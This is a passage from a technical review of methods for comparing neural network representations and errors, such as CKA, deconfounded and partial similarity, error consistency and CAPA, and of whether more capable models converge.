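*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, included a similar contrast between true and random labels. It tested whether networks with the same degree of label randomisation were more alike than networks with different degrees, scoring each measure on a scale where 1 means perfect separation. For the last hidden layer of ResNet18 on a set of 100 ImageNet classes, CKA scored 1.00 and projection-weighted CCA scored 0.81. So by CKA, two networks trained on random labels were always more alike than one trained on random labels and one trained on true labels.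 The 2018 experiment used different networks and images, but CKA might have given a different result there as well.

The experiment also provides little evidence about capability itself, because its two groups differ in whether their labels follow the content of the images, whereas weak and strong classifiers normally learn the same meaningful labels. It does show that learning the same answers isn't enough for networks to develop similar later layers, at least as measured by CCA. Whether the task rewards the same visual features also seems to matter.

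In a second experiment, Morcos and colleagues varied the width of their networks and trained five at each width. To keep layer size from affecting the CCA distance between networks, they compared a random subset of 128 filters from each network's final layer. Wider networks were more alike and more accurate on new images, and the correlation between test accuracy and CCA distance was −0.96. This is an early version of the capability trend, but width and accuracy rose together, so we can't tell from the correlation which of them made the networks alike. Stopping the wide networks at the narrow networks' loss would have helped separate the two.

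### Training method at equal accuracy

Later researchers asked whether models of similar accuracy also behave alike when they are trained differently. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared image classifiers that differed in settings, architecture, training framework or training data. The more two models' training methods differed, the less correlated their errors were. Combining two models that were each about 76.5% accurate on ImageNet produced an accuracy of 83.4%.

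That gain gives a rough upper limit on how often both models were right. If the combination was right only where at least one of them was, both were right on at most 69.6% of the images, compared with 76.5% if their errors were identical and 58.5% if their errors were independent. The limit is approximate because a combination can occasionally be right when both models are wrong. But equal accuracy clearly did not determine how much the models' outputs agreed, even within a single pair.

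*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) made a narrower comparison, between convolutional networks and vision transformers with similar ImageNet accuracy and computing needs. One model of each type learned from labelled images, and the other learned by matching images with captions, a method called CLIP. The models differed in the kinds of mistakes they made, how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and how well their features transferred to other tasks.

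Both studies mainly concern behaviour, so they don't show how similar the models' representations were by CKA or the neighbour score. Meding and colleagues compared 13 ImageNet networks of similar accuracy and found that such differences are easier to see on some images than on others (described in a later section).

### Training objective and the choice of images

Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, examined the representations directly. They collected 64 pretrained vision models and divided them by training objective:

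- 30 supervised models, which had learned to predict labels;
- 20 self-supervised models, which had learned from images alone, for example by recognising two altered views of the same picture;
- 14 image-text models, which had learned to match pictures with text.

They calculated the CKA of every pair of models on each of 23 image datasets, using up to 10,000 images per dataset. To measure performance, they trained a linear classifier on each model's representations of each dataset and recorded its accuracy on separate images.

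They first tested whether pairs of models that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on another. For every two datasets, they correlated the pairs' CKA values. The correlation averaged 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.12, so the ranking of the pairs carried over fairly well but not completely.

How well the similarity ranking carried over depended mainly on the training objective, and much less on architecture or model size. The ranking was most stable among self-supervised models and least stable for pairs of one supervised and one image-text model. Image-text models were the most similar to one another overall, but high similarity doesn't imply a stable ranking.

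Some of these factors are hard to separate. For example, only image-text models were trained on the very largest datasets, and all the models trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection with about 21,000 classes, were supervised. As a check, Ciernik and colleagues picked six reference models, a convolutional network and a large vision transformer for each of the three objectives. Whichever reference model they used, the ranking of its similarities to self-supervised models was again the most stable.

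Training data can also matter when it is less varied. Four architectures trained on Places-365 had more stable similarities than the same four trained on ImageNet. The abstract of *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* called the objective "the most crucial factor" in an earlier version and "a crucial factor" in the version published in 2025.

Ciernik and colleagues then compared each pair's CKA with its *performance gap*, the absolute difference between the two models' accuracies. If models with similar accuracy also have similar representations, the correlation should be negative. The result depended on the kind of images:

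| Kind of dataset | Examples | Correlation between CKA and performance gap |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images from one domain | Flowers, pets, cars | Strongly negative, except for house numbers |
| Natural images from many domains | ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | Varied; weak for ImageNet |
| Specialised images | Medical scans, satellite photographs | Weak |
| Images that test structure | Textures, facial expressions | Strongly negative, but from only three datasets |

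A weak correlation between accuracy gap and CKA doesn't by itself count against convergence. Two poor models can have the same accuracy and still be very different, as the Anna Karenina scenario predicts. Such pairs have a small gap and a low CKA, so they weaken the correlation even if all the good models are alike.

On ImageNet, many pairs of models performed well and still had low CKA, but there were no such pairs on flowers or pets. Accurate models therefore need not have similar representations on ImageNet, at least as CKA measures similarity. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that the Platonic hypothesis may hold for some kinds of images and not for others.

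They suggest that varied photographs offer many clues, such as an object's background, so models can succeed by using different ones. Telling one flower from another may depend on fewer features. They did not measure how many clues each dataset contains. They also note that some of the models had trained on ImageNet, which could have given those models features that work well only on that dataset.

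The number of classes could also contribute. Shared labels raise CKA much less with 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, than with a few dozen, as in the pet dataset. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the house-number dataset has only ten classes and was the exception among the single-domain datasets.

The performance gap also can't be used to test the capability trend, because it is zero for two equally bad models as well as for two equally good ones. A better test would compare the CKA of weak pairs with that of strong pairs that have the same output agreement, but Ciernik and colleagues' analysis of performance doesn't include output agreement.

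### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Training the same network several times with different random seeds removes differences in design, data and objective. The first two tests in ReSi use this approach. Klabunde and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of architecture and dataset, which gives 45 pairs, and measured the similarity of their last hidden layers.

In the first test, they correlated each pair's similarity with its difference in accuracy. In the second, they correlated similarity with the difference in the two networks' outputs, measured in two ways. One counts the inputs on which the networks give different answers. The other uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, to compare the probabilities the networks give to all answers. Both tests use rank correlation, and a score of 1 means that similarity always falls as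 the difference grows.

*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) reported results for more networks on the same tests. The table combines results from both papers for CKA and for *Jaccard similarity*, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of inputs on either list and is closely related to the mutual nearest-neighbour score. The output differences are Jensen–Shannon divergences.

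| Network and data | CKA and accuracy difference | CKA and output difference | Jaccard and accuracy difference | Jaccard and output difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, a network for graphs, on Flickr | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| BERT, a language model, on film reviews | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| SmolLM2, a larger language model, on film reviews | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| ResNet18 on 100 ImageNet classes | 0.36 | 0.30 | −0.11 | 0.36 |

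In six of the eight comparisons, similarity follows differences in output more closely than differences in accuracy. The clearest example is BERT, where the accuracy difference between two networks barely predicts their CKA, while the difference in their outputs predicts it fairly well. This supports matching models on output agreement rather than accuracy alone.

The relation is still loose, since a rank correlation of 0.5 means that output differences account for about a quarter of the variation in the similarity ranks. The rest could come from noise or from internal differences that don't affect the answers. The 45 pairs are also weaker evidence than 45 independent pairs would be, because each network appears in nine of them.

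Klabunde and colleagues restricted the comparison to networks that differ only in seed, to avoid other differences between them. Such networks usually have very similar accuracies, which makes any link with accuracy hard to detect. The low correlations therefore don't imply that accuracy matters as little across the range that the capability trend covers, from very weak to very strong models.

Comparing several layers at once can strengthen the link between representational similarity and behavior. Khandait and Gerken turned each layer's similarity matrix into a table of probabilities of moving from one input to another, with moves between similar inputs more likely. They then multiplied the tables from several layers and compared the products across networks. For BERT, this version of CKA had a correlation of 0.43 with accuracy differences, compared with −0.06 for ordinary CKA. For SmolLM2,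 a related measure had a correlation of 0.74 with output differences.

Layers spread across the whole network worked best in the accuracy test, and the deepest hidden layers worked best in the output test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing layers to suit each test. The result for outputs fits the idea that shared answers mainly affect the layers closest to the output.

The new measures helped less with image classifiers. Across all the old and new measures, the highest correlation with accuracy differences was 0.38 for ResNet18, 0.18 for the deeper ResNet101, and 0.32 and 0.19 for two sizes of VGG, an older convolutional design. For these networks, equal accuracy is weak evidence that two models are similar inside.

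## What similarity remains after labels or outputs are removed?

Two networks of equal accuracy can still share most of their correct answers. A more direct control removes the labels or outputs from the similarity score and measures the similarity that remains. Labels are easy to remove, at least in an idealised case. For the two ten-class networks that shared nothing but their labels, the score falls from 0.98 to 0. Outputs are harder to remove, because a researcher who removes too little can mistake what remains of them for convergence, while removing everything that a language model outputs leaves nothing to compare in its last layer.

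### Subtracting one similarity matrix from another

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), Cui, Kumar and colleagues developed the basic method for a related problem. Images with similar pixels tend to get similar representations in a network's first layers, even if the network has learned nothing, so two networks can reach a high CKA merely because they received the same images.

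Cui and colleagues made two copies of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and added different random noise to every weight in each copy. On 20 images from CIFAR-10, the first layers of the noisy copies had a CKA of 0.99. The intact network and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 reached only 0.95, although they should have much more in common than the noisy copies.

Their remedy, *deconfounded CKA*, has four steps:

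1. Compute the network's similarity matrix $K$ for the chosen layer, and a similarity matrix $K_0$ from the raw pixels of the same images.
2. Find the number $\alpha$ that makes the entries of $K-\alpha K_0$ as small as possible in total squared size. This is a regression with one coefficient, and the solution is $\alpha=\langle K,K_0\rangle/\langle K_0,K_0\rangle$.
3. Keep the residual $K-\alpha K_0$, the part of the similarity matrix that pixel similarity doesn't predict.
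4. Do the same for the second network, and compute the CKA of the two residuals.

A genuine table of inner products has no negative eigenvalues, but a residual may have some. Cui and colleagues therefore discard the components with negative eigenvalues and rescale the rest before step 4. After the correction, the two noisy copies scored 0.43 and the intact pair 0.72, which is the expected order.

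For a larger test, they compared the ImageNet network with 50 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They counted how many of these pairs were significantly more alike than pairs of random networks. They made the random networks either by adding strong noise to trained weights or by shuffling the weights within each layer.

| Block of the network | Pairs found with CKA (noise / shuffling) | Pairs found with deconfounded CKA (noise / shuffling) |
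|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 2 | 94% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 3 | 0% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 4 | 0% / 28% | 100% / 100% |
| 5 to 8 | 0% / 0% | 0% / at most 4% |

The correction made a large difference in blocks 3 and 4 and almost none in the last four. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deep layers may really differ, since ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes. They also suggest that pixel similarity may affect deep layers in a way that subtraction can't undo.

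A multilingual language model was fine-tuned on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian text, and was expected to change more for languages less like English. The rank correlation between a language's similarity to English and the fine-tuned model's similarity to the original was −0.36 with CKA and 0.92 with deconfounded CKA, so an uncorrected score can show a trend in the wrong direction.

### The same regression with labels

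Nothing in the regression requires $K_0$ to come from pixels. To remove labels, a researcher replaces it with the label similarity matrix $Y$, with entries of 1 for a shared label and 0 otherwise. With centred matrices, the residual is

$$R_K=\bar K-\frac{\langle \bar K,\bar Y\rangle}{\langle \bar Y,\bar Y\rangle}\,\bar Y.$$

The researcher can remove the effect of outputs by building a similarity matrix from each model's answers or probabilities and including it in a regression. The regression can also include other matrices, such as those for pixels and labels, with a separate coefficient for each.

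In the example with four photographs of cats and trucks, networks A and B both record the object with size $a$, but only A records the light and only B the direction. Subtracting the label matrix removes the object completely. A's residual matrix then has +1 for two photographs in the same light and −1 for two in different light, and B's follows the same rule for direction. Multiplying the matching entries of the two residuals gives eight products of +1 and eight of −1, which sum to 0, so the residual score is 0. It stays at 0 however large $a$ becomes, whereas ordinary CKA rises towards 1.

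For this kind of regression, we don't even need to compute the residuals. If negative eigenvalues are kept, the residual score depends only on three ordinary CKA values:

$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)-\mathrm{CKA}(K,Y)\,\mathrm{CKA}(L,Y)}{\sqrt{\big(1-\mathrm{CKA}(K,Y)^2\big)\big(1-\mathrm{CKA}(L,Y)^2\big)}}.$$

This is the standard formula for a *partial correlation*, the correlation between two quantities after removing what a third predicts in each. In the earlier example of two ten-class networks that share only labels, each network's CKA with the label matrix is about 0.991. The product of these two values, 0.982, equals the networks' CKA with each other, so the numerator is 0.

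The denominator is small for accurate classifiers. Here it is only 0.018, so a small measurement error in the numerator changes the score a lot. If the CKA of the two networks were measured as 0.985 instead of 0.982, the residual score would be 0.15 instead of 0. As a network becomes more accurate, labels tend to account for more of its similarity matrix, so residual scores are least reliable for the best models.

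The score also depends on the number of images. Every image is very similar to itself, so the diagonal entries are large in both residuals even if the networks' private details are unrelated. With 500 private dimensions and $n$ images, these entries alone produce an expected score of about $500/(n+500)$, or 0.33 for 1,000 images and 0.05 for 10,000. The score falls to about 0 only with very many images or an estimator that corrects for the diagonal. Cui and colleagues used 20 images to compare noisy copies, so this effect may account for some of the 0.43 that remained.

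### How large is the remainder?

A residual score measures how alike the residuals are, but not how large they are. Two networks could score 1 even if the residuals make up a tiny part of each similarity matrix. *Variance partitioning* measures their size directly. The researcher predicts one network's similarity matrix $L$ from the label matrix, then from the other network's matrix $K$, then from both, and records the share of squared variation that each regression explains.

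In the ten-class example, the labels alone explain 98.2% of $L$, and $K$ alone explains 96.5%. Together they still explain 98.2%, so $K$ adds nothing to the labels. Even if the residuals, the parts of the networks' similarity structure that the labels don't explain, had matched perfectly, $K$ could have added at most 1.8 percentage points. To assess a claim of convergence, we would want to know both how similar the residuals are and how much of the similarity structure they make up.

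### Distances instead of inner products

*Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities* (Székely and Rizzo, 2013) presents a version of partial correlation for tables of distances. It builds on *distance correlation*, which is 0 only if two sets of measurements are statistically independent, so it can detect curved relationships that CKA with ordinary inner products would miss.

The partial version centres each distance matrix so that its diagonal is 0 and each row averages 0. It then subtracts the best-fitting multiple of the label matrix from each and correlates the residuals. The centring corrects the diagonal problem described above. Székely and Rizzo provide a significance test for whether the score differs from 0.

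A researcher could also subtract a matrix that comes from a third network. For example, they could subtract a weak model's distances from those of two strong models, then test whether the strong models share anything that the weak one lacks. This comes close to testing whether models converge as they become more capable.

However, the method still subtracts only one multiple of one matrix, so a score of 0 doesn't prove that two networks are independent given the label. A related quantity, conditional distance correlation, measures this dependence more directly. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger) develops efficient estimators of it and uses them in training to stop networks from relying on misleading cues in biased data.

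### Removing labels from the activations

A researcher can also apply the regression to the representations themselves, predicting each neuron's activation from the labels and keeping the prediction errors. With one indicator variable per class, this subtracts the class mean from each representation. The prediction errors form a new set of representations, so a researcher can compare them using any similarity measure, including the nearest-neighbour score.

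Subtracting class means removes more than subtracting the label matrix does. Suppose two networks represent beagles and poodles as +1 and trucks as −2, and encode nothing else. In the label matrix, all three classes are equally different. Subtracting it leaves a residual in which beagles resemble poodles and neither resembles trucks, so the two networks get a residual score of 1, whereas subtracting the class means leaves nothing to compare. If excess similarity includes agreement on which classes belong together, as it has so far, the label matrix is the better control. Subtracting class means tests only for agreement about differences within a class.

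Regression on many variables can also remove similarity by accident. With $q$ variables and $n$ inputs, it removes roughly $q/n$ of the variance even if the variables are unrelated to the representations. With Huh and colleagues' 1,000 scene photographs, subtracting the means of all 365 classes would remove over a third of the differences within classes. Fitting the regression on one set of inputs and applying it to another avoids this.

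The simplest alternative is to compare only inputs of the same class. For CKA, the researcher scores each class separately and averages the scores. For nearest neighbours, the search covers only the image's own class, so two unrelated networks score about $k/(m-1)$ with $m$ images per class. A third option, which works with any measure, is to shuffle one network's representations among the images of each class and compute the score again. Shuffling preserves the labels and the layout of the classes, so the drop in the score measures how similarly the networks represent individual images within a class.

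### Which answers to remove

Labels are only one of several things a researcher might remove, and the choice determines what can count as convergence:

| What the researcher removes | What it accounts for | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | Grouping by the correct answer | Shared mistakes, shared confidence, which classes are neighbours |
| Each model's predicted labels | Grouping by the model's own answers, right or wrong | Shared confidence, shared second choices |
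| Logits of a classifier | The scores of all the classes | Dimensions of the last layer that don't affect the answer |
| A language model's full next-token distribution | The log-probabilities of all the tokens | Usually nothing in the last layer; parts of earlier layers |

True labels are the same for every model, but predicted labels and logits differ between models. Removing only a model's own outputs may therefore leave variation in its matrix that the other model's outputs would predict. Researchers can prevent this by regressing each model's matrix on the outputs of both models.

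Sometimes removing labels has no effect. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave language models descriptions of objects, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. They compared the models by correlating their similarity matrices, a method called *representational similarity analysis* (RSA). The more accurately a model named the objects, the more its matrix resembled that of LLaMA3-70B, a strong open model (rank correlation 0.87). Models above 70% accuracy formed a cluster, and models below 50% were more scattered.

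Here each object has its own word, so the label similarity matrix has ones only on the diagonal. Subtracting this matrix doesn't change the similarity between different objects, so these labels can't explain the trend, but the models' probabilities still might. Two good models that answer "moon" may both give some probability to "planet", while weak models spread probability over unrelated words. Testing this would require removing the similarity of the models' next-token distributions.

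### Why removing all logits leaves nothing

Removing a language model's complete output runs into a mathematical limit. The model's logits are $z=Wh$, where $h$ is the last hidden state. The output matrix $W$ has one row per token and one column per dimension of $h$, and so far more rows than columns. If $W$ has full column rank, meaning that every change in the hidden state changes at least one logit, then $W^\top W$ is invertible and

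$$h=(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top z.$$

The hidden state is thus a linear function of the logits, so a linear regression on all of them predicts it perfectly. The residual is 0 for every input, whatever the model has learned. Two language models would have no excess similarity in the last layer even if they shared a detailed model of the world, because anything the last layer contains also affects the logits. In practice, rounding errors would leave tiny residuals, and the CKA between them would be meaningless.

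Log-probabilities differ from logits only by a constant for each input, so removing either gives the same result unless some change in the hidden state raises all the logits equally. When a classifier has few classes, removing its outputs leaves more of the representation to compare. In Kornblith and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, regressing out the ten logits leaves at least 54 of the last layer's 64 dimensions, provided the representations use all 64.

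Regressing the similarity matrix instead of the activations avoids an empty residual, but the residual is hard to interpret. Networks C and D, described earlier, gave identical probabilities for object and light but recorded the object with different strengths. If object and light contribute equally to the logits, subtracting the logit similarity matrix leaves C with a positive residual for light and a negative one for object, while D's is the reverse. Their residual score is −1, the lowest possible, although the outputs determine both representations completely. Cui and colleagues' correction for negative eigenvalues would change the score to 0, but neither score is evidence about structure beyond the outputs.

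Researchers can remove only part of the output, such as the 50 directions in which the logits vary most, but the result then depends on how many directions they choose. They can also compare earlier layers, where the logits don't determine the representation, but this requires many inputs because regression on the logits can remove variance by chance. With 2,000 sentences, regression on the logits of the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, could remove 38% (768/2,000) of the variance in an unrelated layer.

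### When removal is incomplete

Removing too little can be as misleading as removing too much. Suppose again that two ten-class networks share only their answers, but the matrix that the researcher subtracts records those answers imperfectly. If the networks' ordinary CKA is $c$, and the subtracted matrix has a CKA of $\rho$ with the structure they really share, the partial-correlation formula gives a residual score of

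$$\frac{c\,(1-\rho^2)}{1-c\,\rho^2},$$

as long as the imperfections are unrelated to the networks' private details. The correct residual score is 0 in every row of this table:

| Share of variance that separates the classes | CKA before removal | Residual score if $\rho=0.99$ | Residual score if $\rho=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
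| 50% | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Even a nearly perfect control leaves most of the false similarity when the labels dominate both networks, and the leftover grows as the classes become more distinct. If better models separate classes more clearly, an imperfect control would therefore produce a residual score that rises with capability even without convergence. To establish convergence, a researcher has to show both that the capability trend survives the removal of labels and that the control was accurate, for instance by testing it on simulated networks that share only their answers.

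A control can easily be imperfect. A dataset may contain wrong labels, or the researcher may record a single sampled answer from a language model instead of its probabilities. Differences in confidence also make the control imperfect. The label matrix treats all cat pictures as equally good examples of a cat, but networks may represent "cat" more strongly for a clear picture than for a blurry one. If both networks represent the class about 1.6 times as strongly for the clearer half of the images, $\rho$ already falls to 0.95.

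Removing probabilities instead of labels helps only partly, because the relation between probabilities and representations isn't linear. In a task with two answers, a logit difference of 5 gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.993, and a difference of 10 gives it 0.99995. The representations may differ by a factor of two while the probabilities hardly differ, so linear regression on probabilities can't remove this variation. Regressing on logits avoids the problem in the last layer, but earlier layers may hold information about the answer in a form that only later nonlinear steps make available, and the regression would miss it.

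Cui and colleagues checked for nonlinearity by adding higher powers of pixel similarity to their regression. This hardly improved the fit in shallow layers and improved it slightly in deep ones. The check covers only pixels, so it provides little reassurance about outputs.

### Many categories or only dogs

One recent comparison suggests that categories can strongly affect which networks appear most alike. The Re-Align Workshop's *The Re-Align Hackathon* describes the 2026 Re-Align Challenge, in which competitors had to find the 20 vision models with the most similar representations and the 1,000 images on which models differ most. The organisers scored both tasks with CKA.

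*Dogs aren’t Cars*, which is based on winning entries in both tasks, reports that the lowest-capacity models were the most similar. Its explanation is that small models have no room for idiosyncratic features, so they keep mainly the category information any competent classifier needs. When the images showed only dog breeds, differences within the category became visible, and models with different architectures disagreed. The paper concludes that CKA across many categories measures shared task competence more than shared representation.

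The ten-class calculation supports part of this explanation, since CKA depends on how much of a network's variance the labels account for, and not directly on accuracy. A small network with little other variance could score higher than a large, more accurate one. But competitors were looking for extreme sets of models and images, so the result doesn't show how similarity changes with capacity in general. Limiting the images to dogs also doesn't remove every label, because ImageNet treats breeds as separate classes. Regressing out the label matrix would test the explanation more directly. If categories alone make the small models alike, their CKA scores should be low after the regression.

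Architecture may matter too. The Re-Align Workshop's *Announcing Accepted Re-align Challenge Reports* describes a leading entry that also found the highest similarity among lightweight convolutional networks, though this may be the same work. Another entry, *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, found that sets of models with similar architectures scored higher than mixed sets. Its best set consisted of closely related convolutional networks and had an average CKA of 0.73.

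In that entry, a mixed set of convolutional networks and transformers had an average CKA of 0.96 on Imagenette, which contains ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, but only 0.68 on the challenge's own images. With ten distinct classes, we would expect labels alone to produce a high CKA. The two image sets may differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the number of classes.

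### Agreement within a class

In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) removed the effect of labels by comparing images within each class. For every pair of classes, such as animals and cars, they found the direction in each network's representation that best separates the two. They measured each image's position along this direction, then correlated the positions between two networks separately for each class. The correlation is high if the animals that one network places closest to cars are also the ones the other network places closest to cars. Because all the images in each correlation have the same label, the label can't raise it.

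They applied the method to 43 networks trained on ImageNet and to recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys, using 3,200 images in eight classes. After correction for noise, the similarity score between the two monkeys was 0.57, and the average score between networks and monkeys was 0.29. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to be less similar to the monkey recordings, with a correlation of −0.70.

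The networks resembled one another about as much as the monkeys did, and networks from the same architectural family were much more alike than networks from different families. Qian and colleagues conclude that the networks don't seem to converge on a single solution, even though they all learned from the same dataset.

This is evidence against the idea that better classifiers generally become more like biological vision. It is less informative about convergence among networks, because it correlates accuracy with the networks' similarity to monkeys, not to each other. The method also removes only the label and keeps the graded strength of each answer, so two networks can still score as similar because they are confident about the same images. Regression on logits would remove that agreement too.

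### Separating next-word prediction from brain alignment

Research on language and the brain offers a way to control for performance without removing a model's entire output. Language models that are better at predicting the next word also tend to be better at predicting people's brain activity. Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, asked whether next-word prediction fully explains this relationship. They used three versions of GPT-2 and brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book. For each model, they fitted a linear map from its last layer to the brain activity and tested the map on a held-out part of the chapter.

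Regressing the last layer on the logits would have left essentially nothing to align with the brain. Instead, Merlin and Toneva compared changes in performance, in three steps:

1. They scrambled the word order in each 20-word passage. The model still received the same words, but it predicted the next word less well and matched the brain less well.
2. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on other parts of the chapter and scrambled its input in the same way. They chose a stage of fine-tuning at which scrambling reduced next-word prediction by about as much as in the original model.
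3. They subtracted the original model's loss of brain alignment from the fine-tuned model's loss.

Information about individual words is the same before and after scrambling, so it can't explain the difference in step 3. Next-word prediction can't either, provided that equal drops in prediction cause equal drops in brain alignment. But in all three versions of GPT-2, the fine-tuned models lost more alignment in two language areas, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus. Merlin and Toneva suspect that the extra alignment comes from information about how words combine, such as syntax.

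The evidence is suggestive at best. The study had only eight readers, who differed a great deal, so statistical significance was hard to reach. The correlation between next-word prediction and brain alignment was 0.61, so the assumption about equal drops holds only approximately. The method also matches models on how much their prediction worsens but not on which words they predict, so their outputs could still differ in ways that affect brain alignment. Less alignment remained in the larger models. Merlin and Toneva attribute this to the short fine-tuning text, from which a model that already predicted well had little to gain.

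## Do better models share more mistakes than their accuracy explains?

Researchers can control for performance by comparing models' mistakes, which shared correct answers can't explain, instead of removing labels or outputs from a similarity score. Two large studies found that more accurate language models share more mistakes than their accuracies predict. But some benchmark questions have wrong official answers, which can produce the same trend in models that share only their correct answers.

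### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced *error consistency* to test whether image classifiers and people fail on the same images. For every image, they recorded only whether each observer was right or wrong. The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are $p$ and $q$ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

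$$c_{\text{exp}}=pq+(1-p)(1-q).$$

Error consistency is the observed agreement beyond this level, as a fraction of the most that is possible:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

This is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters. It is 0 if the two observers' errors are independent and 1 if they fail on exactly the same images.

By chance, two models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of images and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Two models with 50% accuracy agree on 50% by chance. Suppose the observed agreement is 88% for the accurate pair and 66.7% for the weak pair. The accurate pair's agreement is then 6 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, and the weak pair's is 16.7 out of a possible 50. Kappa is therefore one third for both pairs, although their raw agreement differs by about 21 points.

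*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) rewrites the numerator of kappa as twice the covariance between the two observers' right-or-wrong records. If both observers are equally accurate, kappa is the correlation between these records. Accuracy fixes the average of each record but not whether the errors fall on the same items. In the paper's data, 34 of 45 vision models recognised silhouettes more accurately than ten human observers did, but only four of those 34 were as consistent with the humans as the humans were with one another.

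Kappa still depends on accuracy. Two models with 50% accuracy can score as low as −1, but two with 90% accuracy can't score below −0.11, because they must both be right on at least 80% of the items. Unequal accuracies also limit the maximum, so if one model is right on 95% of items and the other on 85%, kappa can't exceed 0.46. Kappa is also noisier for accurate models, because they make few errors to compare. Two of Geirhos and colleagues' four experiments used 160 images. With that many images, and accuracies unchanged, one more shared error raises kappa by 0.025 for two models with 50% accuracy and by 0.07 for two with 90%.

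A few questions that every model gets wrong barely affect the kappa of weak models, which make many other errors, but can largely determine the kappa of strong ones. Correcting for the number of errors doesn't correct for this difference in which questions the models get wrong.

### Which wrong answer?

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ. If two models fail on the same half of a multiple-choice test but never choose the same wrong option, their error consistency (kappa) is still 1.

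A stricter measure is *agreement when both models are wrong*, which is how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions they both answer incorrectly. Shared correct answers therefore can't raise the score. Random wrong answers would match one third of the time with four options and one ninth of the time with ten.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined both ideas in *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement*, or CAPA. It has the same form as kappa but uses the probability each model gives to each option. The observed agreement is

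$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}}=\frac1n\sum_{x}\sum_{o}p_1(o\mid x)\,p_2(o\mid x).$$

Here $x$ runs over the $n$ questions and $o$ over the options for each question. The inner sum is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities.

The expected agreement is

$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac1n\sum_x\frac{1}{m_x-1},$$

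where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and $m_x$ is the number of options. The first term is chance agreement on the correct answer. The second is chance agreement on a wrong one, assuming that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is then $(c^{p}_{\text{obs}}-c^{p}_{\text{exp}})/(1-c^{p}_{\text{exp}})$.

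If each question has four options and both models are certain of every answer, CAPA is 0.25 instead of 1 for the two models that fail on the same half of a test but choose different wrong options. It would be 1 only if their wrong answers matched too.

Because CAPA uses probabilities, it also depends on how confident the models are. Suppose two identical models choose the right option out of four on 70% of the questions, and always give their chosen option a probability of 0.7 and each other option 0.1. Their CAPA is only 0.26, because random draws from their probabilities would often differ. If they gave their chosen option a probability of 1, their CAPA would be 1. CAPA can therefore rise with capability merely because better models are more confident. A researcher can check for this by computing CAPA from the models' top answers alone.

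### Two studies of language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used data from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard 2 tests models with openly available weights, while Stanford's Helm also includes commercial models. Both use versions of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to computer science.

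Kim and colleagues then used regression to predict each pair's agreement from the models' accuracies and other characteristics. The other characteristics included company, base architecture, size and generation on Hugging Face, but only company was available on Helm.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032, mostly with ten options | 14,042, with four options |
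| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Mean agreement when both are wrong | 0.423 | 0.60 |
| Effect of having the same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Effect of having the same base architecture | +0.076 | Not available |
| Two models one standard deviation above average accuracy, compared with two average models | +0.050 | +0.136 |
| Two models one standard deviation below average accuracy, compared with two average models | −0.004 | −0.083 |

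The last two rows combine the regression's two accuracy terms with their interaction. On Helm, agreement rises steadily from weak pairs to strong ones. On Hugging Face, weak pairs agree about as much as average pairs, and only strong pairs agree more. The difference between strong and weak pairs on Hugging Face is 0.054, which is smaller than the effect of a shared architecture. Kim and colleagues started from the 500 most accurate models on the leaderboard, which leaves out the weakest models and may flatten the trend.

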